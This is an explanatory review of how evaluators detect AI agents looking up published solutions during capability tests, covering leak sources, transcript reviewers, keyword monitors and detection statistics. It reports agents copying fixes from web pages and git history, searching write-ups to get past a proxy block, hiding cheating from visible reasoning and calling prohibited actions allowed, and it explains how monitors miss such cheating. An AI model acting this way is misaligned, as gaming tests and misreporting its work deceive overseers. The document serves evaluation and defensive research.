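# Detecting when AI agents look up published solutions during capability evaluations

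## What solution lookup is and how it differs from other causes of inflated scores

A capability evaluation tests what an AI agent can do. Evaluators give the agent a task, let it use tools such as a command line or a browser, and score what it submits. Many of these tasks come from public sources, mainly old security competitions and already fixed software bugs, so a single web search often turns up a complete solution. Solution lookup happens when an agent gets the answer, or a worked solution to the same task, from a source the evaluators did not intend it to use. The run still counts as a pass, so the score mixes the ability being tested with the ability to find the answer.

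Cheating, which includes solution lookup, can make an evaluation result unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### How an agentic evaluation runs

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make it an agent, evaluators connect it to a task through software called a harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how the harness runs the model in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. The commands run in a sandbox, usually a disposable container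 with its own file system, and the evaluators decide how much of the internet the sandbox can reach. The transcript is the record of every message, command and output in the run.

When the agent stops, an automatic scorer checks its submission. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Scorers for security and coding tasks mostly check outcomes. These checks are cheap and objective, but they give a copied answer the same score as a derived one.

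Capture-the-flag tasks are an especially clear example of solution lookup. In these competitions, contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program or analyze a set of files to recover a hidden string called the flag. Cybench is a benchmark of 40 such challenges from past human competitions. The agent gets the challenge description and the files or the address of a target server, works in its sandbox, and submits a string, which the scorer compares with the stored flag. Competitors often post write-ups afterwards, and some include the flag. An agent that copies the flag from a write-up gets the same score as one that extracts it from the server.

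OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes SWE-bench, the best-known bug-fixing benchmark. Each problem starts from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a code change. The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the issue is properly fixed. Others pass both before and after a proper fix, and are there to catch changes that break something else. The benchmark's builders also have the reference fix, which is the change the project's developers made. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the reference fix passes and an empty change fails on all 642 tasks in their revised benchmark. So an agent that obtains the reference fix and copies it accurately is almost certain to pass.

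### Lookup, memory and gaming the scorer

Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating in a November 2025 overview from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it, so that passing is no longer good evidence of what the task should measure. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended.

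Solution lookup is also called solution contamination or, when it happens through web search, search-time contamination. For CAISI to count a case, the information must also go beyond both what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the real situation the task imitates. A developer fixing a live bug cannot read next month's patch, so an agent that reads it during a test does not show how it would perform on the job.

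An agent can game a grader without a published solution. In CVE-Bench, the agent must attack a server through one specified vulnerability, but the scorer only checks for an effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, achieved this by sending the server an endless stream of random data. It hadn't looked anything up, and it passed because the scorer accepted any crash.

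Training contamination is a third cause of inflated scores. The test material was in the model's training data, so the model may remember the answer. CAISI points out that lookup can happen even when the benchmark appeared after the model's release and there is no risk that the test material leaked into training. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Using newly written tasks prevents the model from relying on memory, but it doesn't prevent lookup once somebody posts a solution. Running the agent in a sandbox without internet access stops web lookup, but the model can still recall answers from training, a limit that Dan and colleagues concede for their own locked-down benchmark. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on search agents, calls lookup external leakage and training contamination internal leakage.

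Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Gui counts recall from training as honest work because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses a category called ground truth access, which covers leaked answers, web-accessible solutions and apparent memorization. A rate of ground truth access can therefore include recall as well as lookup, and it is seldom possible to tell from the submission alone whether a fix came from memory or from a web page. Lookup and grader gaming can also occur in the same run. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the coding-agent company Cursor, mentions an agent that obtained the hidden test files (lookup) and then hard-coded the exact error message they checked for (grader gaming).

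The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating more broadly. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating as an agent's attempt to reach the goal through a shortcut or unintended solution, using an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. This covers lookup, grader gaming, and attacks on computers other than the agent's target, including the one it runs on. Failed attempts also count. By contrast, Hamin and Edelman's wording refers to a model solving the task, and CAISI reports failed attempts separately as unsuccessful cheating.

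AISI uses the word without necessarily implying an intention to deceive, and CAISI doesn't require one either. CAISI's *Background* page also sets aside whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution broke the task's implicit expectations. Only the evaluator's intention matters for the validity of a measurement. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an agent can follow every rule, doing nothing more unusual than searching or opening a file, and still produce a score that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

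### Where solutions leak from

The public web is the obvious source of published solutions. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in its default configuration, repaired a Go package called xz, in which a function named ReadUvarint could be made to read input without limit. Immediately after reading the bug report, the agent made four web fetches about ReadUvarint, and the fourth returned the developers' own patch. Eleven turns later the agent submitted a fix, cited the address it had copied from, and passed. Le and colleagues note that search engines index public issues and security advisories within hours, and that a function name or issue number is usually enough to find the right page. Even with the search tool switched off, an agent with a command line can download pages itself.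 CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did this on Cybench, downloading write-ups through the command line and searching them for the standard prefix of the flag.

Agents can also find solutions in the task environment, without internet access. Evaluators build a bug-fixing task by cloning a public repository and resetting it to a point before the fix. In git, the version-control system these repositories use, resetting moves a pointer without deleting anything. As Gui explains, the later commits (saved versions of the code) stay on disk until a clean-up command prunes them, so an agent that runs the right command may still find the fix. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for security repairs and found that six left the full history in place. Other leftover files can also contain the solution. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes one model that copied the missing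 function out of a build folder and another that recovered it from a parallel copy of the source code. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and agents found it.

The evaluation harness can also leak the solution. In an early version of their harness, Le and colleagues let the agent read a folder that held both the build instructions it needed and the scorer's files, including the developers' patch. The agent spent its first six tool calls in that folder, and its edits were textually identical to the patch. The folder also contained the patch's identifier and the address of the original issue, which an agent with web access could have used to find the same answer.

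*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a data leak in an agent harness. The official "few-shot" agent for TAU-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, loads worked examples from a file into the model's prompt, and that file leaked benchmark data. This is lookup only in a loose sense, because the agent never searched for the data, but the score is just as unreliable. The paper discards every result from that harness.

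### Why the line is hard to draw

Solution lookup is hard to police because agents have many legitimate reasons to go online or read old commits. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists the legitimate uses found in its own transcripts. Installing software packages was the most common, and on security tasks agents also consulted documentation and FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography challenges. The same command can be used for ordinary work or to look up a solution. Agents often run a package installer to get a missing dependency, but OpenAI's o3 used one to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and then read the repaired code.

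Use of repository history is even harder to classify. Gui ranks behaviour by how far it goes beyond what an engineer could legitimately access. Gui treats listing commits on every branch as normal practice, even if the output happens to include a later commit. Searching later commits for the fix is low severity, recovering unreferenced commits from git's raw storage is high, and searching the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests is critical.

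That scale does not settle every case. Le and colleagues gave an agent a bug in bluemonday, a Go library that strips dangerous code out of web pages. The bug was a recurrence of an earlier issue, number 56, which the bug report mentioned. The agent searched the history for that number, found a commit with the exact change it needed, and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues class this as leakage, though they grant that a developer "would do exactly the same thing." The pass looks legitimate under CAISI's realism test, as long as the commit predates the bug, because a real developer would have had that commit too. Le and colleagues ask whether the workspace contained the solution, while CAISI asks whether a developer would have had it on the real job, and for a recurring bug the answer to both questions can be yes.

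Some benchmarks test search itself. BrowseComp, for example, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web, so forbidding retrieval would make no sense. *Glasseek* still counts it as leakage when the agent retrieves the benchmark's own answer key from a mirrored dataset or reads an earlier agent's solution. Jain similarly points out that some coding evaluations measure how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real project, and that broad access may be part of those tasks.

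Evaluators also leave some rules unwritten. CAISI found that its Cybench prompt had not told models to avoid online flags and write-ups. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict, forbidding agents to look up any additional information about the vulnerability. CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as human researchers do, so the new wording permits this but prohibits looking up detailed analyses and exploit code. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without.

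If the prompt doesn't mention looking up solutions, an agent that looks up a flag has broken no stated rule, so the run is weak evidence about its willingness to disobey. The pass is still worthless as a measure of hacking skill. It also distorts comparisons between models, because a model that guessed the evaluators didn't want lookups and avoided them will score lower than one that looked up the flag.

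### Attempts, lookup-assisted passes and score inflation

Reports of lookup use similar-looking figures that measure different things. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tried to obtain a solution, whether or not it found one. It can be high even when the score is sound. When Gui pruned the history and blocked the network, leaving no answer to find, nearly every model tested still tried to find one. Network activity is an imperfect proxy for attempts. In Dan and colleagues' tests with the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. Only the second figure is close to an attempt rate, and a download does not prove that the agent read the fix.

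The rate of lookup-assisted passes counts runs that the scorer marked correct and in which the agent used a looked-up solution. Shao and colleagues insist that a run remains valid if the agent could have read a file but did not. Mohl and colleagues make a similar distinction in their severity scale, where clear access to the answer scores 2 and access that changed the pass or fail result scores 3. Reports use different denominators. CAISI gives successful lookups as a share of all logs (0.3 percent on Cybench, as a lower bound), whereas Jain's headline figure, 63 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, is a share of successful runs.

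Score inflation is the measured score minus the score that the same agent would get without access to the solution. Shao and colleagues call it the Mislead gap and write it as G = S_exploit − S_intended. It is usually smaller than the rate of lookup-assisted passes, because an agent may look up something it could have worked out. If λ is the share of all runs that are lookup-assisted passes, and s is the share of those that the agent would have passed anyway, then

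inflation = λ × (1 − s),

provided that closing off the solution changes nothing else.

Inflation can be much smaller than λ, as Jain's results show. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent with open access and retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its passing runs, so λ was about 55 percent of all runs. With the git history sealed and the internet restricted, the score fell to 73.0 percent. The inflation was therefore 14.1 points, about a quarter of λ, which puts s at about 0.74. Direct counts give similar values. In Dan and colleagues' work, an unnamed frontier model copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and it still solved 237 of them (68 percent) with GitHub blocked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that 8 of 11 problems were still solved correctly in a rerun with the leaks removed.

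The "about 70 percent" figure can't be assumed for other tests, because s depends on how hard the tasks are for the agent. Gui found attempts concentrated on the hardest problems, where s should be low. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions drawn from published papers, Shao and colleagues measured a gap of 0.447 on a 0-to-1 scale between runs that closely matched the source paper and runs on the same tasks without it. That gap describes only the affected runs, so it corresponds to 1 − s, and it is larger than the quarter to a third in the coding cases.

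The formula's condition also matters because two other effects can make the score drop by more than lookup had inflated it. Agents do not pass every solvable task every time, so they will fail a few by chance when they rerun tasks they have already passed. Blocking the network can also cut off packages and documentation that the agent was allowed to use.

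## Reviewing transcripts for signs of lookup

A transcript records how an agent reached its answer, so reviewers can use it to tell a copied fix from a derived one, which the scorer cannot do. In an example from SWE-bench Verified given by Mohl and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a bug in the web framework Django. It searched the repository's history and found the later commit that fixed the bug. It noted that its own copy of the code lacked the fix, then wrote the identical change, including the explanatory comments. A transcript can also suggest that an agent remembered something rather than looked it up. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a program's secret key "is known to be" a certain word and used it to forge a login cookie. The key did not appear earlier in the log, so the model most likely remembered it.

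Few evaluators can read all their logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,518 runs totaling 5.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 3.7 million per run. Evaluators therefore rely on automatic detectors, which range from keyword counts to agents that search a whole collection of transcripts.

### Keyword counts

The simplest detector searches transcripts for commands that could reveal a solution. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi, reports that the official SWE-bench containers still held the future commits with the fixes. The team trained Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, in these uncleaned containers. They tracked how often it tried to view those commits by counting keywords such as `git log --all`, a command that lists the commits on every branch. The count covers only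 Qwen3-32B. For Xiaomi's own MiMo model, the team used repaired containers and reported no such behaviour.

A keyword count takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time, which makes it useful for following a trend over thousands of training runs. But it is a crude measure of lookup, because it doesn't show whether the history contained the fix, or whether the agent read it and used it. Gui's severity scale classes listing commits on every branch as normal practice, so an agent may run the command that the Xiaomi team counted without looking for a fix. The count also misses any lookup that uses a command not on the list.

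### Lists of suspicious behaviour

A more careful detector uses a list of behaviours and the log evidence for each. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists seven for coding tasks. "Solution artifact retrieval" means obtaining the fix itself, as shown by a downloaded patch file or a copied code change. "External fix lookup" means searching the web for information specific to the solution, for example by pasting in the exact title of the issue. "Repository-history mining" means using git commands to search old commits, tags or raw storage. The other four mostly concern tampering with tests or writing code to fit them.

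The team measured how often each behaviour occurred in training runs and how often those runs passed. Agents retrieved a solution artifact in 4.3 percent of runs, and 72.3 percent of those passed, compared with 60.0 percent of all runs. They mined the repository's history in 21.1 percent of runs, of which 56.6 percent passed. The team had removed future commits from the repositories, so there was little left to find. A keyword counter would have flagged about a fifth of all runs for mining the history, even though it brought no visible advantage.

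The 12-point advantage for runs that retrieved a solution doesn't measure score inflation, because agents may look up solutions mainly on tasks that are harder or easier than average for them. The true benefit is larger than 12 points if those tasks are harder, and smaller if they are easier.

Wang and colleagues turned their list into a monitor for use during training. It checks each run's commands, network connections, git operations, opened files and final code change against a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence, the leak it points to and the response. A run that matches a high-risk pattern receives a lower reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new transcripts, prioritizing runs that passed or set off the monitor, and the team adds any new method that recurs to the patterns.

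After this training, the share of test runs that both passed and set off the monitor fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The share that passed without setting it off rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. However, the same monitor was used to penalize the model in training and to measure the results. A model that learned to look up solutions in a way the patterns did not match would also set off fewer alarms, and its passes would count as clean. Updating the patterns guards against this only after someone has noticed the new method.

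### How CAISI built its reviewer

Unlike a search for fixed patterns, a review by a language model can take an action's context into account. CAISI used language models to review its old evaluation logs and describes how it developed the rubric, the written instructions on what to flag.

The first reviewers were deliberately "overzealous", because a person can discard a false flag, but nobody learns about a kind of cheating that the reviewer never flags. One early approach flagged any internet search. Another gave the reviewer the expected solution and had it flag every successful run that solved the task differently.

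People then read the flagged runs and decided which flags were correct. CAISI had the automated reviewer return the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person could go straight to them. CAISI also stored the human labels, which let it check later versions of the reviewer without labelling the runs again.

Next, CAISI had several models independently review the same transcripts. It looked for borderline cases where the models disagreed and used those cases to find and rewrite unclear rules.

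The reviewers also needed information that the transcripts did not contain. They struggled to tell whether the agent had passed, so CAISI added the original score. They raised false alarms especially on capture-the-flag tasks, because organizers hide flags in many ways and a legitimate route to one can look like a shortcut. Their reliability improved significantly when CAISI supplied the intended solution, such as the reference fix for SWE-bench or a write-up or working attack script for Cybench. However, distributing a benchmark's solutions for reviewers also makes those solutions easier for agents to find, so CAISI suggests that developers could share them only on request.

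CAISI also gave the reviewers examples for each benchmark of what to flag and what not to flag. The reviewers also raised fewer false flags when CAISI updated the review to use its improved task prompts, which gave the agents clearer rules.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the finished design, in which three models each receive the rubric, the transcript and the task information. For every type of cheating that applies, a model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. It can also mark the case as an "unintended solution" if the cheating led directly to the pass. CAISI then combines the scores and reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. If a model that flags nothing counts as zero, a case flagged by only one model can't reach that threshold, because even a score of 10 would average 3.3.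 This averaging would filter out one model's false alarms, but it would also discard lookups that only one model catches.

### What CAISI found

CAISI found four solves on Cybench's 40 tasks that relied on lookup, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none by the other models it reviewed, which included Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes and had run some models more often than others, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking the models.

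Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. In two of those runs, or 0.08 percent, o3 passed by finding and reading a newer version of the code. Hamin and Edelman report this rate as 0.1 percent.

CAISI also searched for agents that read future commits, because other SWE-bench users had reported this. It found runs in which Opus 4 viewed such commits, but none in which the model saw the fix for the issue it was solving. In one of these runs, Opus 4 searched the history for a string of numbers from the tests and found a later commit that changed related tests, which a keyword count would have recorded as a lookup.

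People confirmed every successful case, but CAISI warns that its reviewer may have missed others, so the counts are reliable only as minimums. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, for example by combining words from the task description, but none succeeded. o3 also tried unsuccessfully to make the SWE-bench tests load a newer copy of the library it was fixing.

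These low rates do not apply to newer models. Jain's figure for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro is 63 percent of successful runs, which is hundreds of times higher, although the benchmark and the denominator are different. CAISI has since moved its own coding evaluations offline.

### Adding keyword checks to a reviewer

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company dreadnode gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model attempted every task under each of three prompts. One had no rule about cheating, one included an instruction not to search for the flag or solution, and one listed the prohibited actions, with automatic failure as the penalty. The agents could search the web and fetch pages.

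A Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewer read each transcript first. The researchers checked several hundred by hand and found that the reviewer did well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. The average run in the study had about 111, so this weakness affected ordinary runs. The only sign in a long transcript may be one search among hundreds of messages of honest work. In one run, Sonnet 4.6, this time as the agent, spent over 200 messages trying to reach a web address that a proxy server blocked. At message 217 it searched for a write-up of the challenge by name. From the write-up, the agent learned that a doubled slash in the address would get past the block, and it went on to solve the task.

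The researchers therefore added a program that searches every transcript for competition names, words such as "writeup", and commands that read flag files. It flags too much by design, because a command that prints a flag file is cheating if the agent runs it in its own sandbox but legitimate if the agent sends it to the target server as part of an attack. The reviewer looked again at each action that only the program had flagged, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. If neither the reviewer nor the program found anything, the run normally counted as clean, so a lookup that both missed would have stayed in the score.

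When the prompt contained no rule, 78 of 210 passes (37.1 percent) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The cheating involved web search in 96 percent of cases.

### Searching across transcripts

Some patterns stand out only when an auditor compares many runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) built a tool called Meerkat for this purpose and described its findings in *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*. Meerkat groups similar transcripts into clusters. An agent then searches across the clusters for a behaviour that the auditors have described in plain language, and investigates anything suspicious further.

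On Cybench, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 percent). Kouremetis and colleagues note that four models were responsible and that they searched for public write-ups or overwrote tests, so the 16 may not all be lookups. Stein and colleagues also reported six runs that used repository history, and they had to correct their own count of history lookups downward. Such lookups are easy to overcount because an agent can read a future commit that doesn't contain the fix, as CAISI saw with Opus 4.

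Meerkat also found harnesses that supplied answers to the model on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's version of USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems. Teams that enter Terminal-Bench run their own harnesses, so they control what the model sees.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes two such entries. Pilot, from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's test folder when it set up the agent. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its own testing code. The organizers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. The other entry, ForgeCode, begins by writing background instructions for the agent in a file called AGENTS.md. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file.

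Stein and colleagues recalculated ForgeCode's score, which fell from 81.8 percent to about 71.7 percent. The Terminal-Bench team also rescored the affected trials. A ten-point drop is large for a leaderboard, where neighbouring entries can be a point or two apart.

A reviewer that looks for suspicious actions by the agent can easily miss answers supplied by the harness. If the instructions already contain the solution, the agent doesn't need to search for it and is right to follow the instructions. The leak is easier to recognize when many runs from the same harness start with unusually specific advice that turns out to be correct.

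### Why three audits of Cybench disagree

The three audits produced very different rates for the same benchmark.

| Audit | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Solves by lookup, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes that involved cheating, as a share of successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule in the prompt | Passes with any sign of cheating, as a share of successful runs | 37.1% |

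Part of the difference arises because the two rates use different denominators. Kouremetis and colleagues' 78 passes came from 506 runs, so if we divide by the number of runs, as CAISI does, their rate would be 15.4 percent, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have suppressed cheating with instructions in their prompts. This can't explain CAISI's low rate, because CAISI's Cybench prompt didn't tell agents to avoid online flags and write-ups either. A more likely reason is that CAISI's agents reached the web through the command line or Python, whereas dreadnode's had a search engine tool. Dreadnode also tested newer models.

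Kouremetis and colleagues treat the search query itself as a violation, even if it returns nothing. An agent that searched for a write-up, found none and solved the challenge by itself would count as a cheated pass. Their 37.1 percent is therefore probably higher than the share of passes that depended on a lookup, but the published rates do not show by how much.

### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

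In a July 2026 study, AISI tested two apparently easier ways to detect cheating. One is to ask the agent afterwards whether it did anything prohibited. The other is to read its visible reasoning, the text that some models write while working through a problem.

The study covered five models on AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs per model. A language-model monitor labelled each run, and every model attempted to cheat in some of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

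| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates use AISI's broad definition, which covers all cheating attempts, not only lookup. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the internet for solutions more than the other models did, while the Claude models more often got around sandbox restrictions. A model's place in the table is therefore a poor guide to how often it looks up solutions. With 475 runs per model, chance alone can move each rate by two or three points in either direction, so the order of neighbouring models is also uncertain.

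AISI regards the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. The rates are lower bounds as long as missed attempts outnumber wrongly flagged runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false flags and estimated the miss rate using examples of cheating that people had found by hand.

Asking the models did not work reliably, because they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts and described the attempts as wrong less than half of the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks that in some of these cases the model may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. Either way, an evaluator who asks about cheating will only learn about actions that the model considers cheating.

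Visible reasoning was no better at revealing cheating. Opus 4.7 decides for itself how much reasoning to write before each action, and it wrote none in 87 percent of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40 percent of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. AISI also saw models consider in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

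*Truthgate* (2026) reports a more hopeful result about asking models whether they cheated. It gave a mid-tier model programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The model cheated often and almost never mentioned this in its reports, but when the researchers asked it directly, a language-model judge could identify every case of cheating from its answers. Each task involved a single function and the model always cheated in the same way, so there was little room for an honest misunderstanding. AISI's tasks were longer and their rules took more interpretation, so they are the better guide to real evaluations. Asking still takes so little effort that it is worth doing, provided that evaluators give no weight to a denial.

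### How many flags are right

Even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when lookups are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a lookup, and that the reviewer catches 95 percent of the lookups and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other runs. The reviewer will flag 95 lookups and 198 clean runs, so only about a third of the 293 flags will be correct.

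In general, let π be the share of runs with a lookup, s the share of lookups that the reviewer catches (its sensitivity), and f the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, most runs are clean, so the share of flags that are correct depends much more on f than on s. In the example, raising the reviewer's sensitivity from 95 to 100 percent would barely change that share, but halving the false-flag rate would raise it to almost 50 percent.

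The raw flag rate is also a bad estimate of how common lookups are. The reviewer in the example flags 2.93 percent of runs, nearly three times the true rate. An evaluator who knew s and f exactly could calculate the true rate as π = (flag rate − f) / (s − f). In practice f is uncertain, and the result is very sensitive to it. If f could be anywhere between 1 and 3 percent, the same 293 flags would be consistent with a true lookup rate anywhere from zero to about 2 percent. Having people check the flagged runs avoids this problem, but it doesn't find the lookups that the reviewer missed.

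Real reviewers can be much less accurate than the invented one. Mohl and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detect ground truth access when reviewing transcripts. They ran both models on 1,081 transcripts and compared the models' judgments with human labels for 333 of the transcripts, weighted to represent the whole set.

| Reviewer | Violations caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
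|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |

The last column depends on how common violations were. Under the formula above, the figures imply that roughly 13 to 16 percent of these transcripts contained one, which is plausible for such a broad category. If only 1 percent had, about 4 percent and 8 percent of the same reviewers' flags would have been correct.

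Many of the false flags came from CVE-Bench, where the reviewers flagged almost every run, probably because the task itself consists of obtaining information that the target should protect. The human labels were also imperfect. Graders reasonably disagreed about what counted as a violation, and they could see the reviewers' output while labelling the test transcripts, which may have biased them towards it.

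A second reviewer should help, but less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the invented example, if two equally good reviewers made independent errors and a run was flagged only when both agreed, they would flag about 90 real lookups and only 4 clean runs. The gain from the real reviewers was much smaller. When Mohl and colleagues averaged the two reviewers' grades and rounded down, 64 percent of flags were right, against 62 percent for Sonnet 4.6 alone, and the pair caught slightly fewer violations. CAISI's practice of giving the reviewer the intended solution looks more promising than adding reviewers because it addresses a cause of the errors.

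*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, used a GPT-5 agent to inspect 46 runs for cheating. Manual review confirmed that every run the agent flagged as suspicious contained real cheating, such as copying finished results from another run. The sample is too small to establish a low false-flag rate, because even if all 46 runs had been clean, zero false flags would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 percent. The agent also did not flag some runs that may have contained cheating.

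Sample size also limits what an evaluator can conclude from a review that finds no lookups. If a share π of runs contain a lookup and the reviewer catches a share s of those, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is (1 − πs)ⁿ. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a violation rate of 5 percent takes about 75 clean transcripts if human graders catch 80 percent of violations, and about 120 if an automatic reviewer catches half. Ruling out CAISI's rate of 0.3 percent on Cybench would take about 2,000 with the same automatic reviewer. A few dozen transcripts can therefore reveal a serious problem with a benchmark but are too few to show that lookups are rare.

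### What transcripts leave out

A transcript can show that an agent looked up a solution, but not what it would have scored otherwise. Kouremetis and colleagues count only passes without signs of cheating towards the solve rate and treat the other passes as inflation. With no rule against cheating in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks, 8 of them cleanly, so they describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. With a short instruction not to cheat, it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly. The researchers estimate that two runs of one model can differ by about four tasks by chance, which is too few to explain the rise from 8 clean passes to 20. Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of the tasks on which it had cheated, so its original score was inflated little or not at all, and the 8 clean passes were a severe underestimate of its ability.

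Other passes do appear to have depended on the lookup. On a cryptography challenge called failproof, the models passed 12 times across the three prompts and cheated in all 12 passes. Transcripts can look alike whether or not the agent needed the lookup, so an evaluator has to see what the agent does when it can't get the solution.

The transcript may also be incomplete. According to Terminal-Bench, a company called OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the program file of its agent, OB-1, which a transcript of messages and commands might not show. An agent can also write a script that downloads a page and uses its contents without printing them. The transcript would then contain the script but not the page. A log of network traffic, kept outside the sandbox, would at least record the connection.

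Evaluators also need to keep the transcript where the agent can't edit it. *Truthgate* advises against scoring agents on any record they control, including test results from their own workspace and transcripts stored there. This is a precaution for now, because the agent in a small trial never noticed that it could alter its transcript. In the same trial, the judge did not always quote the transcripts word for word, so a person who checks a flag should read the original log, not the judge's summary.

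## Checking what search agents retrieved

Some evaluations allow web search because they measure how well an agent answers questions with a search engine. In these evaluations, a search query is no sign of cheating, but the search engine may return a page that contains the test question and its answer. To detect such lookups, evaluators have to check which pages the search returned and what they contained.

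Question-and-answer benchmarks leak easily. Their developers publish the questions and answers so that others can run the test, and people then copy the dataset, quote it in papers and discuss it on forums. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave the first formal account of this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They work at Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks they tested. They define search-time contamination as a search giving the agent clues about an answer because the retrieved material, such as a copy of the answer key, derives from the evaluation set itself. A textbook page that explains the relevant chemistry is a legitimate source.

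### Matching addresses

Han and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine.

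The researchers logged the address of every page the agents retrieved and checked the addresses with a few lines of code. The code marks a question as contaminated if any page retrieved for it has an address containing both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a site where many developers host datasets.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
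| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

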